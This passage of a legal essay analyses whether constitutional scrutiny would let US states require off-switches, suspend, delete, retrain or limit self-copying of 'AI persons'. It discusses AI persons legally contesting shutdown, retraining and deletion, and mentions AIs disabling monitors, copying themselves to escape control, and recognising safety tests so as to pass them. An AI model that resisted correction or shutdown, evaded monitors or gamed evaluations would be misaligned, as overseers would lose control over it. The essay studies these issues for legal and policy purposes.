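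Detention requires more. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Court upheld a federal law that let judges jail defendants before trial, but it stressed that "liberty is the norm" and that this law was a limited exception. The law covered only people under arrest for serious crimes. At a hearing with defence lawyers, prosecutors had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would keep the public safe. The judge had to give written reasons, the defendant could appeal immediately, and federal trial deadlines limited how long the detention could last.

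*Addington v. Texas* (1979) requires the same standard of proof before a state commits someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court thought it unfair to make the patient bear half the risk of a mistake, as an ordinary civil trial would. But it did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that states might never be able to meet that standard. Courts would probably treat predictions about AI persons the same way.

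In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), five justices let Kansas confine Leroy Hendricks, who had sexually abused children for decades, beyond the end of his latest prison sentence. They said that danger alone ordinarily doesn't justify indefinite commitment, and that the state must also prove something more, such as a mental abnormality that makes the person unable to control the behaviour. Kansas had to prove this again every year, beyond a reasonable doubt. The majority added that a state may confine someone it can't treat, and compared this to isolating people with an incurable, highly contagious disease.

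### Four mandates

The forecasts below are inferences from these cases. They assume that the state has solid evidence of a danger to human life.

| Mandate | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| An off-switch in every AI system | Could go either way | Probably survives |
| Emergency suspension with prompt review | Probably survives | Very likely survives |
| Indefinite suspension with individual findings and regular review | Probably survives if AI persons get the protections humans get | Probably survives |
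| Deletion | Almost certainly fails outside rare emergencies | Very likely fails outside rare emergencies |

A law requiring an off-switch in every AI system would cover a harmless bookkeeping system as well as one that attacks hospitals, without any individual finding of danger. The state can reasonably reply that developers have to install the switch before anyone knows which system will need it, because they can't add one to a system that has already escaped. Builders put fire exits in every theatre for the same reason. The burden on the bookkeeping system is also small as long as nobody uses its switch.

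Under intermediate scrutiny, that is probably enough. Under strict scrutiny, an AI person would propose narrower rules. The state would probably have to exempt systems that run on one isolated machine. It could also write a neutral rule requiring every large data centre to be able to cut power to any of its machines within a minute, whether they run an AI person, a bank or a video service.

The neutral rule might be worse for AI persons. If a data centre backs up an AI person's memory once a day, cutting the power could destroy up to 24 hours of it, whereas a purpose-built switch could save everything first. Lawmakers could require data centres to save the memory too, but a power cut still wouldn't stop an AI person with copies elsewhere. The state would need evidence that AI persons survive shutdown this way, and the break-ins of 2026 show that models can reach outside systems but not that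 they can copy themselves to survive a shutdown.

The switch also creates a danger. If one master key could suspend 5,000 AI persons that run hospital networks, anyone who stole it could shut down the hospitals. A state that ignored this risk would have trouble arguing that its law served safety. To reduce the risk, the state could give each system a separate key and require two officials to approve its use.

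**Emergency suspension** is the easiest mandate to defend, because it depends on evidence about one system and has a close human equivalent. The police can arrest a human without a warrant if they have probable cause to believe he committed a crime. Under *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), a judge must normally review the arrest within 48 hours. If officials had to meet the same standard to suspend an AI person, and a judge had to review the suspension by the same deadline, the state would have little unequal treatment to justify.

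Review has to be prompt in practice. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Court allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing but ruled for him because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. He could have served the whole suspension before he got one.

An automatic monitor like the one Alexander and Simon propose would often suspend AI persons on much weaker evidence than the police need to arrest someone. Suppose it watches a million AI persons, 100 of them dangerous, and flags 99% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. It would suspend 99 dangerous AI persons and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of those it suspended would be dangerous.

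Additional checks would quickly reduce the number of harmless AI persons suspended. If a second check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, about 98 dangerous and 100 harmless AI persons remain suspended. After a third such check, about 97 dangerous and 1 harmless remain. But if the checks tend to make the same errors, perhaps because they all use the same model, repeating them achieves little.

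The state could therefore pause a system for a few minutes after the first alarm, and suspend it for longer only after further checks. Because AI can be paused without much loss, officials may need less evidence for a five-minute pause than for an arrest, which takes hours and may lead to someone losing a job. That doesn't justify requiring switches only for AI persons. Under strict scrutiny, the state should also expect to show that slower but more accurate checks would come too late.

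**Indefinite suspension.** To give an AI person the protection humans have against indefinite confinement, the state would need clear and convincing evidence about that AI person, regular review, and some factor beyond danger, such as mental illness. The last requirement is the hardest to apply to an AI. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that Louisiana could not keep a man in a mental hospital just for being dangerous once doctors no longer considered him mentally ill. If a state suspended an AI person because it might choose to commit crimes, the AI person could argue that an equally dangerous but sane human would go free.

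Disease is a closer comparison. Alexander and Simon cite *Barmore v. Robertson* (1922), in which the Illinois Supreme Court let health officials confine Jennie Barmore, a boarding house owner who felt well but carried typhoid, to her home. An AI person whose training left it with a fault it can't correct is in much the same position. The state should have to identify the fault and show that it prevents the AI person from reliably controlling what it does. The state should also have to explain why supervising the AI person's work or cutting off its network access would not be enough.

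With those findings, a law allowing indefinite suspension would probably survive both strict and intermediate scrutiny. A law that let the state suspend AI persons on suspicion alone, or without having to review their cases, would probably fail both, since no comparable law for humans would stand.

Suspension is easy to defend because a system that the state has stopped and stored can't hurt anyone. That also makes deletion very hard to defend, since destroying a stored system adds little safety. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Supreme Court struck down a law that sterilised some repeat offenders, including thieves, but exempted embezzlers. The Court applied strict scrutiny under equal protection, largely because sterilisation would permanently take away a basic right. Deletion would also be permanent, and the system would lose everything rather than one right.

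The state's best argument is that someone could steal or restart a stored system. For a similar reason, governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy the last official stocks of smallpox, which are kept in two laboratories. If the system can design something worse than smallpox, the risk deserves to be taken seriously. But officials could encrypt the files and divide the key among several courts, so that no single thief or official could restart the system. The comparison with humans also weakens the state's argument, because no state may execute a prisoner on the ground that he might escape.

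Two exceptions seem likely. Under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the police may use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect if it is necessary and they have probable cause to believe he threatens others with death or serious injury. If an AI person were attacking a hospital and its shutdown switch had failed, officials could probably wipe the machines it was running on. A state that executes human murderers could also argue that it may delete an AI person convicted of murder after an equivalent trial.

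Under intermediate scrutiny, a state would have a slightly better chance if it could prove that thieves had repeatedly stolen systems from secure storage. It would still have to justify destroying AI persons to prevent crimes that other people might commit.

### A suspension that never ends

Annual review makes sense for human prisoners partly because they get older and may respond to treatment. A suspended AI person does not change, so if the judge looks only at the AI person, the fiftieth annual hearing will be the same as the first.

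The review would have to consider changes in the outside world, such as whether engineers had found a way to correct the fault or hospitals had replaced the equipment that the AI person could attack. *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972) offers some support for this requirement. Indiana had committed a deaf man who could not speak until he became fit to stand trial, although he would probably never be fit. The Court held that the length of a commitment must bear a reasonable relation to its purpose, and that a state holding someone until he becomes fit must be making progress towards that goal. By that reasoning, a state that suspended an AI person until it could be repaired would have to allow attempts to repair it.

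But *Hendricks* allows confinement without a cure, so a state that kept proving the danger could probably keep the AI person suspended for a very long time. A court could make suspension less like deletion by requiring officials to run the AI person from time to time on a sealed computer, where it could talk to its lawyer and give evidence. Alexander and Simon suggest something similar where security allows. This would be closer to prison, which the AI person might or might not prefer to uninterrupted suspension.

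The state would also need to pay for storage. If it left the files with a developer that later went bankrupt, an AI suspended indefinitely could be deleted without a judge's order.

### Ten thousand copies

Suppose officials find a dangerous fault in a model that 10,000 AI persons run on. Giving each a two-hour hearing would take 20,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work for ten judges. AI persons could also copy themselves and overwhelm the courts, much as Hoel fears they would overwhelm elections.

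Two cases about taxes in Denver suggest a way to separate shared questions from individual ones. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court required a hearing for property owners when the city charged them individual amounts for paving a street. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%, and the Court held that the owners had no right to individual hearings. A court could likewise hold a single hearing on whether the shared weights are faulty. Each AI person could then file a short claim that its own memories, tools or later training made it safe.

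A judge would hesitate to apply *Bi-Metallic* to a loss of liberty, since no American court would commit 10,000 humans to hospitals after one hearing. The state would answer that AI copies, unlike humans, can share the same weights. That difference matters because one *Mathews* factor is whether another hearing would reduce mistakes. It would justify a joint hearing on the shared weights, but not a refusal to hear an AI person whose weights had since changed.

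Copies also complicate deletion. It is hard to say that anyone has died if officials delete a copy that has been running for one minute while an otherwise identical one carries on. But if the deleted copy had spent ten years making its own memories and friends, the existence of others with the same original weights would do little to make up for the loss. Courts would probably have to consider how far the copies had diverged, and a cautious state would store every copy rather than delete any.

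### Too fast for a hearing

An AI person might cause harm in seconds, before any official could read an alert. Due process would not be a serious obstacle, because officials can act before a hearing in an emergency, as Chicago's food inspectors did. *Mathews* also supports acting first when the loss is easy to reverse.

The harder problem is that no human would make the initial decision. In *Salerno* a judge decided, and even a police officer making an arrest must use some judgment. One solution is for a judge to approve the conditions in advance. In *United States v. Grubbs* (2006), the Supreme Court allowed search warrants that take effect only when a stated event occurs, such as the delivery of a package. A judge could similarly authorise the immediate suspension of a particular AI person if it tried to disable its monitor or copy itself to an unapproved machine. Officials would bring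 the case back to court within hours.

The state would also have to apply the rule to fast systems that are not persons. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall far enough, whoever or whatever placed the orders. If a state paused an AI person for sending 10,000 suspicious commands in a second but let a human's ordinary software do the same, speed would not explain the difference in treatment.

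## Would limits on what AI systems can do survive?

A capability restriction lets an AI person keep running but limits what it can do. Legislatures could ban building systems above some capability level, bar AI persons from using an ability that humans may use, require retraining that removes an ability, or limit self-copying. A ban on building would probably survive because no AI person could claim unequal treatment. The other restrictions apply to AI persons who already exist, and they would be much more likely to survive if lawmakers aimed them at a danger shown by testing.

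The forecasts below are inferences from decided cases. They assume that the state has solid evidence of a danger to human life.

| Restriction | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on building systems above a set level | Probably never applies, because the ban injures no AI person | The same |
| Ban on AI persons designing pathogens | Probably fails | Could go either way |
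| Forced retraining to correct a proven fault | Probably survives | Very likely survives |
| Forced retraining to remove a useful skill | Very likely fails | Probably fails |
| Total ban on self-copying | Probably fails | Could go either way |
| Limit on the number of running copies | Probably survives if safe models can get a higher limit | Very likely survives |

### Systems that nobody has built

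In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would permanently ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress, but after the November elections Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described the bill as gaining support.

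The government's strongest argument for such a ban is that it injures no AI person. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury, and a system that nobody has trained can't have one. Developers could sue, as would-be parents could if a state closed every fertility clinic, but developers have no protected status, and a court would probably not let them assert the rights of models they had not trained. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that even restrictions on releasing finished models are unlikely to raise equal protection problems under present law.

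Existing AI persons might argue that the ban brands all of them as dangerous, but *Allen v. Wright* (1984) would be a serious obstacle. In that case, parents of Black children challenged tax exemptions for racially discriminatory private schools, although their children had not applied to those schools. The Supreme Court held that the stigma of discrimination gives standing to sue only to people who have personally been denied equal treatment by the government.

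An AI person that wanted more training would have a better claim. Suppose a law caps total training at 10²⁷ operations, and an AI person trained with 8 × 10²⁶ wants another 3 × 10²⁶ to learn surgery. The law would forbid this because the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁷, though a human surgeon may study as long as she likes. The state would have to justify this concrete injury under heightened scrutiny. A narrower law would cap only new systems and let existing AI persons train further in stages, with a test after each.

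According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the Sanders bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason points out that the bill's own sponsors say today's models can automate such research.

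If some of those models were AI persons, a ban on possessing them would amount to an order to shut them down, and they could challenge it immediately. Their strongest objection would be that "could lead to" covers almost any improvement in reasoning. The first half of the superintelligence definition has a similar weakness, since exceeding human cognitive ability doesn't by itself hurt anyone, though the second half describes an actual danger. Lawmakers could ban only building new systems and deal with existing ones through individual suspension hearings. Without that change, the rule against possessing systems with a precursor trait would very likely fail strict scrutiny and probably fail intermediate scrutiny.

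### Designing pathogens

A law that bars AI persons from work that humans may do is the plainest facial classification among capability restrictions. Suppose a state enacts this one:

> No AI person may design a pathogen.

The law defines designing a pathogen as proposing genetic changes meant to make a virus spread more easily, kill more often or evade vaccines.

The state would argue that it can't risk even one mistake, because a virus can't be recalled once it is released. It could also cite *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, which treats the recent use of AI to create new viruses as a sign that AI could help develop weapons that kill tens of millions. But that evidence also helps the challenger. If humans used those AI systems as tools, the law would leave them free to do it again, and an AI person would argue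 that the state has banned AI persons from designing such viruses without banning the viruses themselves.

The obvious alternative is a redraft:

> No one may design a pathogen without clearance.

Humans would go through a background check, and AI persons would go through tests of how they behave when they have the chance to misuse the work.

The redraft would make the law much easier to defend. Its text no longer distinguishes AI persons from humans, so courts would probably apply rational-basis review unless they found that the clearance process was a proxy for being human. Even under heightened scrutiny, the state would no longer have to explain why it had exempted human virologists, and an AI person that passed the tests could work. But AI persons would have to be able to complete the process. If everyone had to submit fingerprints, the law would still exclude AI persons, as the original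 ban did.

To see how the redraft affects safety, suppose 300 humans and 200 AI persons do this work, and three of the humans and ten of the AI persons would misuse it. Assume that clearance catches two of the dangerous humans and, on average, seven of the dangerous AI persons, and never rejects anyone harmless.

| | Original ban | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless AI persons kept from working | 190 | 0 |
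| Dangerous AI persons still working | 0 | 3 on average |
| Dangerous humans still working | 3 | 1 |
| All dangerous workers remaining | 3 | 4 on average |

The redraft leaves one more dangerous worker on average, but the risk of clearing many at once is a bigger problem. If all ten dangerous AI persons run the same model, the tests will probably catch all of them or none. A 70% chance of catching them means a 30% chance that all ten get clearance, whereas a mistake about a human clears only one human. Models may also recognise the tests and behave well until they have clearance.

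The redraft would also be hard to enforce against a human working alone on a laptop, and in an outbreak it could delay scientists who had never needed clearance before. It would also invite a free speech challenge. Mark and Scher write that there is broad precedent for protecting academic freedom under the First Amendment. They discuss AI research, but a university virologist could make the same argument about designing a virus on a computer. An AI person might have raised free speech against the original ban too, but no one would dispute that the virologist has free speech rights. Covering humans would therefore strengthen the state's position on equal protection but might weaken it on free speech.

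Lawmakers could recover some of the lost safety without mentioning AI persons in the law. They could require a second clearance for anyone who runs more than five design projects at once. This would address AI persons' speed and numbers, but it would also cover a large company. They could also require a separate approval before anyone orders the DNA, so that a mistaken clearance would not be enough to produce a virus.

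The original ban would probably fail strict scrutiny because the redraft would achieve most of its purpose. The state's best reply is that screening has a 30% chance of clearing every dangerous AI person at once. A court might accept that argument if real tests showed that no available screening did better. Under intermediate scrutiny, the outcome is uncertain, but the ban would have a reasonable chance if the state proved that AI persons were much more likely than humans to misuse this work, or could do far more damage with it. The redraft would probably survive either test.

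A ban on AI persons running power grids would be harder to defend. Human grid operators must already pass a certification exam, so the state could open the exam to AI persons and add any tests it thought were missing. The ban would very likely fail strict scrutiny and probably fail intermediate scrutiny.

### Retraining and forced medication

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Engineers would have to retrain an AI person to remove a capability, changing its weights until the capability was gone. The closest human equivalent is probably forced treatment with antipsychotic drugs, which also changes how a person thinks.

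The U.S. Supreme Court's *Washington v. Harper* (1990) concerned Walter Harper, a prisoner in Washington State who had refused to keep taking his medication. His records listed at least 20 serious assaults on staff and other prisoners. The Court held that a state may forcibly medicate a prisoner who is seriously mentally ill and a danger to himself or others, as long as the treatment is in his medical interest.

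A psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official made the decision, which didn't require a judge. None of them was treating Harper at the time. He had 24 hours' notice, could question witnesses, had help from an independent adviser and could appeal. Officials had to keep reviewing the treatment while it lasted.

Charles Sell, a former dentist charged with fraud and attempted murder, was too ill to stand trial. The lower courts found that he was not dangerous but approved the drugs anyway, to make him fit for trial. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sell v. United States* (2003), six justices set that order aside. They allowed forced medication for this purpose only under four conditions, each of which has a fairly natural counterpart for retraining:

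1. **An important government interest is at stake.** For an AI person, this would be a specific danger, such as attacks on hospital networks.
2. **The drugs are likely to work, and unlikely to have side effects that make the trial unfair.** Retraining would have to remove the danger without badly damaging the AI person's other abilities, or its capacity to take part in its own case.
3. **Less intrusive treatments are unlikely to achieve substantially the same results.** The state would have to explain why it couldn't just block the AI person's access to outside networks.
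4. **The treatment is medically appropriate.** Retraining would have to be good for the AI person as well as for everyone else.

*Harper* is closer than *Sell* to most safety laws because it concerns danger, and under *Sell* courts should consider danger before fitness for trial. But the *Harper* majority used a lenient test that applies only in prisons, so it would not cover an AI person working at a hospital. Both are due process cases, but a careful legislature would still copy their conditions, because treating AI persons as it treats humans would also help it defend the law on equal protection grounds.

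The state's best argument is that retraining can be kinder than suspension. An AI person suspended for a dangerous fault could go back to work once engineers had corrected it. The Court accepted a similar argument in *Harper*, where it refused to treat physical restraints and seclusion as adequate substitutes for drugs because restraints work only briefly and can injure both the prisoner and the staff.

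An AI person's best answer is that removing a skill does not treat an illness. Suppose it can break into networks because it is an excellent programmer, but it has never attacked anyone. Retraining it to forget how networks fail would serve the public but do nothing for the AI person. No state makes a locksmith forget how to pick locks. *Harper*'s argument about restraints would not help the state much either, since a block on network access can last for years without hurting anybody.

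The case for retraining is much stronger when the AI person has a fault, such as a tendency to attack hospital systems whenever its instructions are vague. Even then, the option of suspension might weaken the state's case for forced retraining. In *Sell*, the Supreme Court noted that if a defendant's refusal to take drugs means long confinement, the government has somewhat less need to bring the defendant to trial. A suspended AI person can't attack anyone, so the state could let it choose between retraining and staying suspended. That is hardly a free choice, but offering it is less intrusive than rewriting the AI person's weights over its objection.

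Retraining is also more permanent than medication. After Harper moved to a prison where he took no medication, his condition worsened and officials sent him back within a month. Retraining lasts until someone reverses it, so the state should save the original weights first, in case retraining damages something that testers did not think to check. If an AI person diagnosed 95% of cancers correctly before retraining and 80% afterwards, a court would want the state to be able to restore its earlier accuracy.

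With those safeguards, retraining to correct a proven fault in a particular AI person would probably survive strict scrutiny and very likely survive intermediate scrutiny. A law that made every AI person forget a useful skill would very likely fail strict scrutiny. It would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too, because the intrusion is severe and access controls are usually available as an alternative.

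### Self-copying and sterilisation

An AI person facing a limit on self-copying would rely on *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that sterilised thieves but exempted embezzlers. A clerk who repeatedly took more than $20 from his employer's till could never face the operation, but a stranger who stole the same amount could. Skinner had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. The jury could decide only whether a vasectomy would harm his general health.

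In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man" and warned that in evil or reckless hands, the power to sterilise could make groups that the majority dislikes "wither and disappear". An AI person would argue that a ban on copying gives humans that same power over AI persons. It might also want a copy so that it can survive if its computer fails.

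The comparison with *Skinner* is imperfect in several ways, most of which help the state. Oklahoma had no evidence that thieves pass on criminal traits that embezzlers do not. A copy of an AI person, however, starts with all of the original's weights, including any faults in them. Chief Justice Stone's concurrence in *Skinner* would let a state protect itself from "demonstrably inheritable tendencies", provided each person first had a chance to show that he lacked them.

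Speed matters even more. Suppose an AI person copies itself once an hour and every copy does the same. After *n* hours there are 2ⁿ of them:

- after 24 hours, about 17 million
- after 33 hours, about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of humans alive

A shortage of computers would stop the copying long before the second day, but an attempt to find enough of them could be dangerous. The human population took nearly fifty years to double most recently. A government that expects too many births has decades to build schools, but officials might have only an afternoon to respond to an AI person that copies itself.

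A limit on copying can also be temporary. The Court stressed that sterilisation allowed "no redemption for the individual whom the law touches", but the state can later lift a limit on copying. Humans also have no equivalent right to copy themselves. A child is a new person with a mixture of two people's genes, and several states, including California, ban cloning a human being.

None of this would save a total ban under strict scrutiny, because a narrower rule is easy to write. The state could:

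- let every AI person keep stored backups that don't run
- limit how many copies run at once, with a higher limit for models that pass safety tests
- forbid anyone, human or AI, to put software on a computer without its owner's permission

Laws against hacking already cover much of the last item, so the state would have to show that these laws were not enough. It probably could, since an AI person with enough money could legally rent 10,000 computers.

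Justice Jackson suggested in his concurrence that if a law covered a narrow enough class, hearings might only need to decide whether a person belonged to it. That could keep the hearings manageable. If a state imposed a low limit only on models with a proven fault, an AI person's hearing could address which weights it runs and whether later training had corrected the fault.

A limit of this kind would probably survive strict scrutiny and very likely survive intermediate scrutiny. A total ban might or might not survive intermediate scrutiny, but it would probably fail if it also prohibited backups.

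### Keeping the rule up to date

A capability restriction that fits the danger well when it passes can fit it badly two years later. Suppose developers need half as much computing power each year to build a system with a given ability. A system that took 10²⁶ operations to build in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029, one-eighth as much. A law that still covered only systems above 10²⁶ operations would miss new systems with the same ability. It would also still restrict older systems that retraining had made safe.

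A rule tied to repeated testing avoids much of this. For example, a state could restrict every model that completes more than 30% of the steps in a published pathogen-design test, and repeat the test every six months and after any retraining. Suppose ten models exceed the limit in the first round. By the second round, retraining has brought four of them below it and six new models have exceeded it, so the rule now covers twelve. A fixed list of the original ten would restrict four models without good reason and miss six dangerous ones. *Sell* offers some support for retesting, because the Court told the government to base any new request on "current circumstances" in case Sell's condition had changed.

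Someone would have to decide when to update the test as models learned to recognise it. According to Wilkins, the Sanders bill would give the head of the new department total authority to define "advanced" AI, using a threshold that can change with the technology. That flexibility would be useful, but a court applying heightened scrutiny would have trouble judging how well a rule fits its purpose if an official can redefine the rule at will. Congress could specify the danger in the statute and let the department change only the test and the passing score, with published reasons for each change.

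An expiry date for the whole rule would stop lawmakers from leaving an outdated restriction in place through neglect. But a deadlocked legislature might let a ban on pathogen design lapse just as models became better at designing pathogens. Each renewal would also give challengers new speeches to search for hostility towards AI persons, and lawmakers could no longer say that they had been thinking of AI systems only as products.

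Combining the two is probably the better design. Tests every six months would determine which models the rule covers, and the rule would expire after four years. If lawmakers had not acted by then, the rule could continue for another 90 days, but only for models that had failed their most recent test.

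## Would heightened scrutiny disable precautionary regulation?

Precautionary regulation applies before a harm has occurred or been shown to be likely. Most precautions that single out AI persons would probably fail strict scrutiny, though a state could still restrict everyone who poses the same danger. Intermediate scrutiny would leave considerably more room for precautions. But courts could block a law for years before upholding it, and because AI changes quickly, the delay might do as much damage as striking the law down.

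### How often laws survive

*Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (Winkler, 2006) examined every strict-scrutiny decision that federal courts published between 1990 and 2003, and found that 137 of 459 final rulings (30%) upheld the law. Winkler was testing the legal scholar Gerald Gunther's often-repeated 1972 description of strict scrutiny as "strict" in theory and fatal in fact.

| Rulings | Number | Laws upheld |
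|---|---|---|
| Religious liberty | 73 | 59% |
| Freedom of association | 33 | 33% |
| Suspect classifications, nearly all racial | 85 | 27% |
| Fundamental rights | 46 | 24% |
| Free speech | 222 | 22% |
| *All federal measures* | 112 | 50% |
| *All state measures* | 191 | 29% |
| *All local measures* | 156 | 17% |

The gap between levels of government was even wider for suspect classifications alone, with courts upholding 52% of the federal ones and 17% of the state and local ones. Officially, the same test applies at every level, but *The Federal Government as a Constitutional Niche in Affirmative Action Cases* (Winkler, 2007) found that lower courts commonly admit to giving federal actors unusual deference. If Congress and a state passed identical laws about AI persons, the federal law would probably have a better chance of being upheld.

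The 27% survival rate should not be treated as the odds for an AI safety law, because about 85% of the suspect-classification rulings concerned affirmative action, in which governments were trying to help groups that had faced discrimination. These programmes did best in police and fire departments, where 48% survived, usually because the department had itself discriminated in the past. A safety law, by contrast, would burden the protected class. Only three of the 85 rulings involved anything like that. One of the three laws survived, but three cases are far too few to give a rate.

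The figures are also old. Winkler found that the survival rate fell from just over 40% in 1990–1992 to 20% in 2001–2003, and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard has since made racial classifications harder to defend. But the study left out unpublished rulings, which probably uphold laws more often. Courts also don't apply strict scrutiny as a single test. Richard Fallon's *Strict Judicial Scrutiny* identifies at least three versions, and it is often unclear which one the Supreme Court will use.

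### A test that is meant to be fatal

The Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) suggests that a law's odds of surviving strict scrutiny are now much worse. Texas required websites with a large share of pornography to check that visitors were adults. The websites argued for strict scrutiny and told the Court that traditional age checks in shops would survive it. Six justices doubted this and wrote that strict scrutiny serves its purpose only if it is "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances".

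The *Paxton* majority counted only one law that had survived strict scrutiny under the First Amendment, the ban on material support for terrorists in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. It discounted *Williams-Yulee*, which upheld a rule on judges' campaign money, because only four of the five justices in that majority thought strict scrutiny applied. The count covers only Supreme Court decisions, and by Winkler's figures, lower courts upheld about 49 speech restrictions in 14 years. But lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court, and anyone challenging an AI safety law would quote *Paxton* prominently.

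The majority upheld the Texas law under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the law restricted children's access and burdened adults only incidentally. Texas did not have to show that filtering software would work less well, or to cover every other site where children might see the same material.

In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court upheld a ban on selling sexual material to minors, although it was "very doubtful" that the legislature's finding of harm was an accepted scientific fact. The *Paxton* majority observed that the Court could not have set that doubt aside so easily under strict scrutiny. So legislators can sometimes act on an unproven harm under a weaker test, but they would have great difficulty doing so under strict scrutiny.

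A court that favored an AI safety law would presumably look for a reason to apply a weaker test before it relaxed strict scrutiny. If the statute named AI persons in its text, and courts treated that classification like a racial one, there might be no such reason.

### Churches in a pandemic

The best modern test of precaution under strict scrutiny is a series of cases about limits on worship during COVID-19. Officials had to restrict gatherings before scientists fully understood how the virus spread. In one way, those limits were easier to justify than AI regulation would be, because the virus was already killing large numbers of people and the danger was widely accepted.

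By late May 2020, California had limited worship services to 25% of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. In the Supreme Court's *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2020), five justices refused to block the limit. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for himself, said officials who act amid medical and scientific uncertainty need especially broad latitude. He noted that California restricted concerts and lectures at least as severely. Justice Kavanaugh, in dissent, accepted that California had a compelling interest in fighting COVID-19 but objected that supermarkets, offices and hair salons had no such cap.

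Kavanaugh's view prevailed within six months, after Justice Barrett replaced Justice Ginsburg. New York had capped worship at 10 or 25 people in areas with outbreaks, however large the building. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), five Supreme Court justices blocked the caps. They called stemming the spread of the virus "unquestionably" a compelling interest, but noted that the state had treated factories and schools less harshly, even though the governor said both had contributed to the spread.

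In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (February 2021), the Supreme Court blocked California's total ban on indoor worship in its worst-hit areas but left in place a 25% capacity limit and a ban on singing. Roberts still favoured deference, but he thought that a limit of zero people in "the most cavernous cathedral" showed too little regard for the worshippers.

Two months later, in *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), the Supreme Court turned this reasoning into a general rule. California let no more than three households gather in a home, for prayer or anything else. Five justices blocked the limit on prayer because shops, salons and restaurants could bring more households together. They held that courts must compare activities by the risk they pose, and that if a state allows other activities with precautions, it must show that worship is more dangerous "even when the same precautions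 are applied".

In all three cases that the officials lost, they had a compelling interest and lost anyway because they had been gentler to somebody else.

Suppose a state lets human engineers adjust the chemicals at a water plant remotely if a second engineer approves each change, but bans AI persons from the work. Without a second approval, AI persons make a dangerous error in 8 of every 100,000 changes and humans in 4. With a second approval, the rate is 1 for both. Under *Tandon*, the relevant rates are those with a second approval. Because they are equal, they give the state no reason for the ban, even though AI persons make twice as many dangerous errors without approval. If the approvals lowered the AI persons' rate only to 6, the state would have a much better case.

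The *Tandon* rule comes from religious freedom law, where unequal treatment triggers strict scrutiny. A law that named AI persons would already trigger it, but comparing their treatment with that of humans would still matter for narrow tailoring. If the state lets humans do similar work under milder conditions, that suggests a milder rule could work for AI persons too.

The cases also suggest that a partial limit is more likely to survive than a total ban, and that an emergency justifies less restriction as time passes. In February 2021 Justice Gorsuch was unimpressed by California's assurance that its ban was temporary, because the ban had been in place since August. In *Tandon*, California had already announced a new policy, but the Supreme Court ruled anyway because officials could have reinstated the old limits. If a state suspended AI persons after a cyberattack, it should expect courts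 to defer to it less in the sixth month than in the first week.

A good evidentiary record might not be enough to save a precautionary law. In *Tandon*, Justice Kagan pointed out in dissent that California's experts had explained, without contradiction, why homes were riskier than shops. People in homes talk for longer, in smaller and less ventilated rooms, and are less likely to wear masks. The majority said that the appeals court had not found shops safer. In *South Bay*, Kagan complained that a 19-line order left officials guessing which restrictions the Court would strike down next. Her complaint was fair, and legislators writing AI laws would have the same trouble. But these were emergency orders, issued without the Court's usual full briefing and argument. A court with more time might read the evidence more carefully.

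### AI laws already before the courts

AI companies already invoke heightened scrutiny to challenge AI laws, arguing that the laws violate the companies' own right to free speech. These cases give some idea of how judges apply demanding tests to laws on a new technology, although none of them treats AI as a protected class.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis 2024) argues that the weights of a language model are a form of speech, because the training text is speech and the people who select and arrange it exercise judgment, much as the editor of an anthology does. A law that targets the size, development or release of such models would therefore have to pass strict scrutiny. Paradis would still allow a good deal of regulation. For example, the algorithms that run a model would get less protection, and a legislature could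 ban AI systems from producing instructions for making illegal drugs.

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein take the opposite view, which Paradis summarises fairly. They argue that no human writes or can read a model's weights, so it is hard to say whose ideas the weights express. Paradis replies that nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. This is a good answer to the point about reading but a weaker one to the point about writing, because a disc reproduces something a person composed. A judge might also decide that a safety law targets what a model can do and restricts expression only incidentally, which would lead to intermediate scrutiny, as in *Paxton*.

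This dispute matters for laws that equal protection would hardly affect, such as a ban on training systems above a certain size. A developer could still challenge that ban as a restriction on speech.

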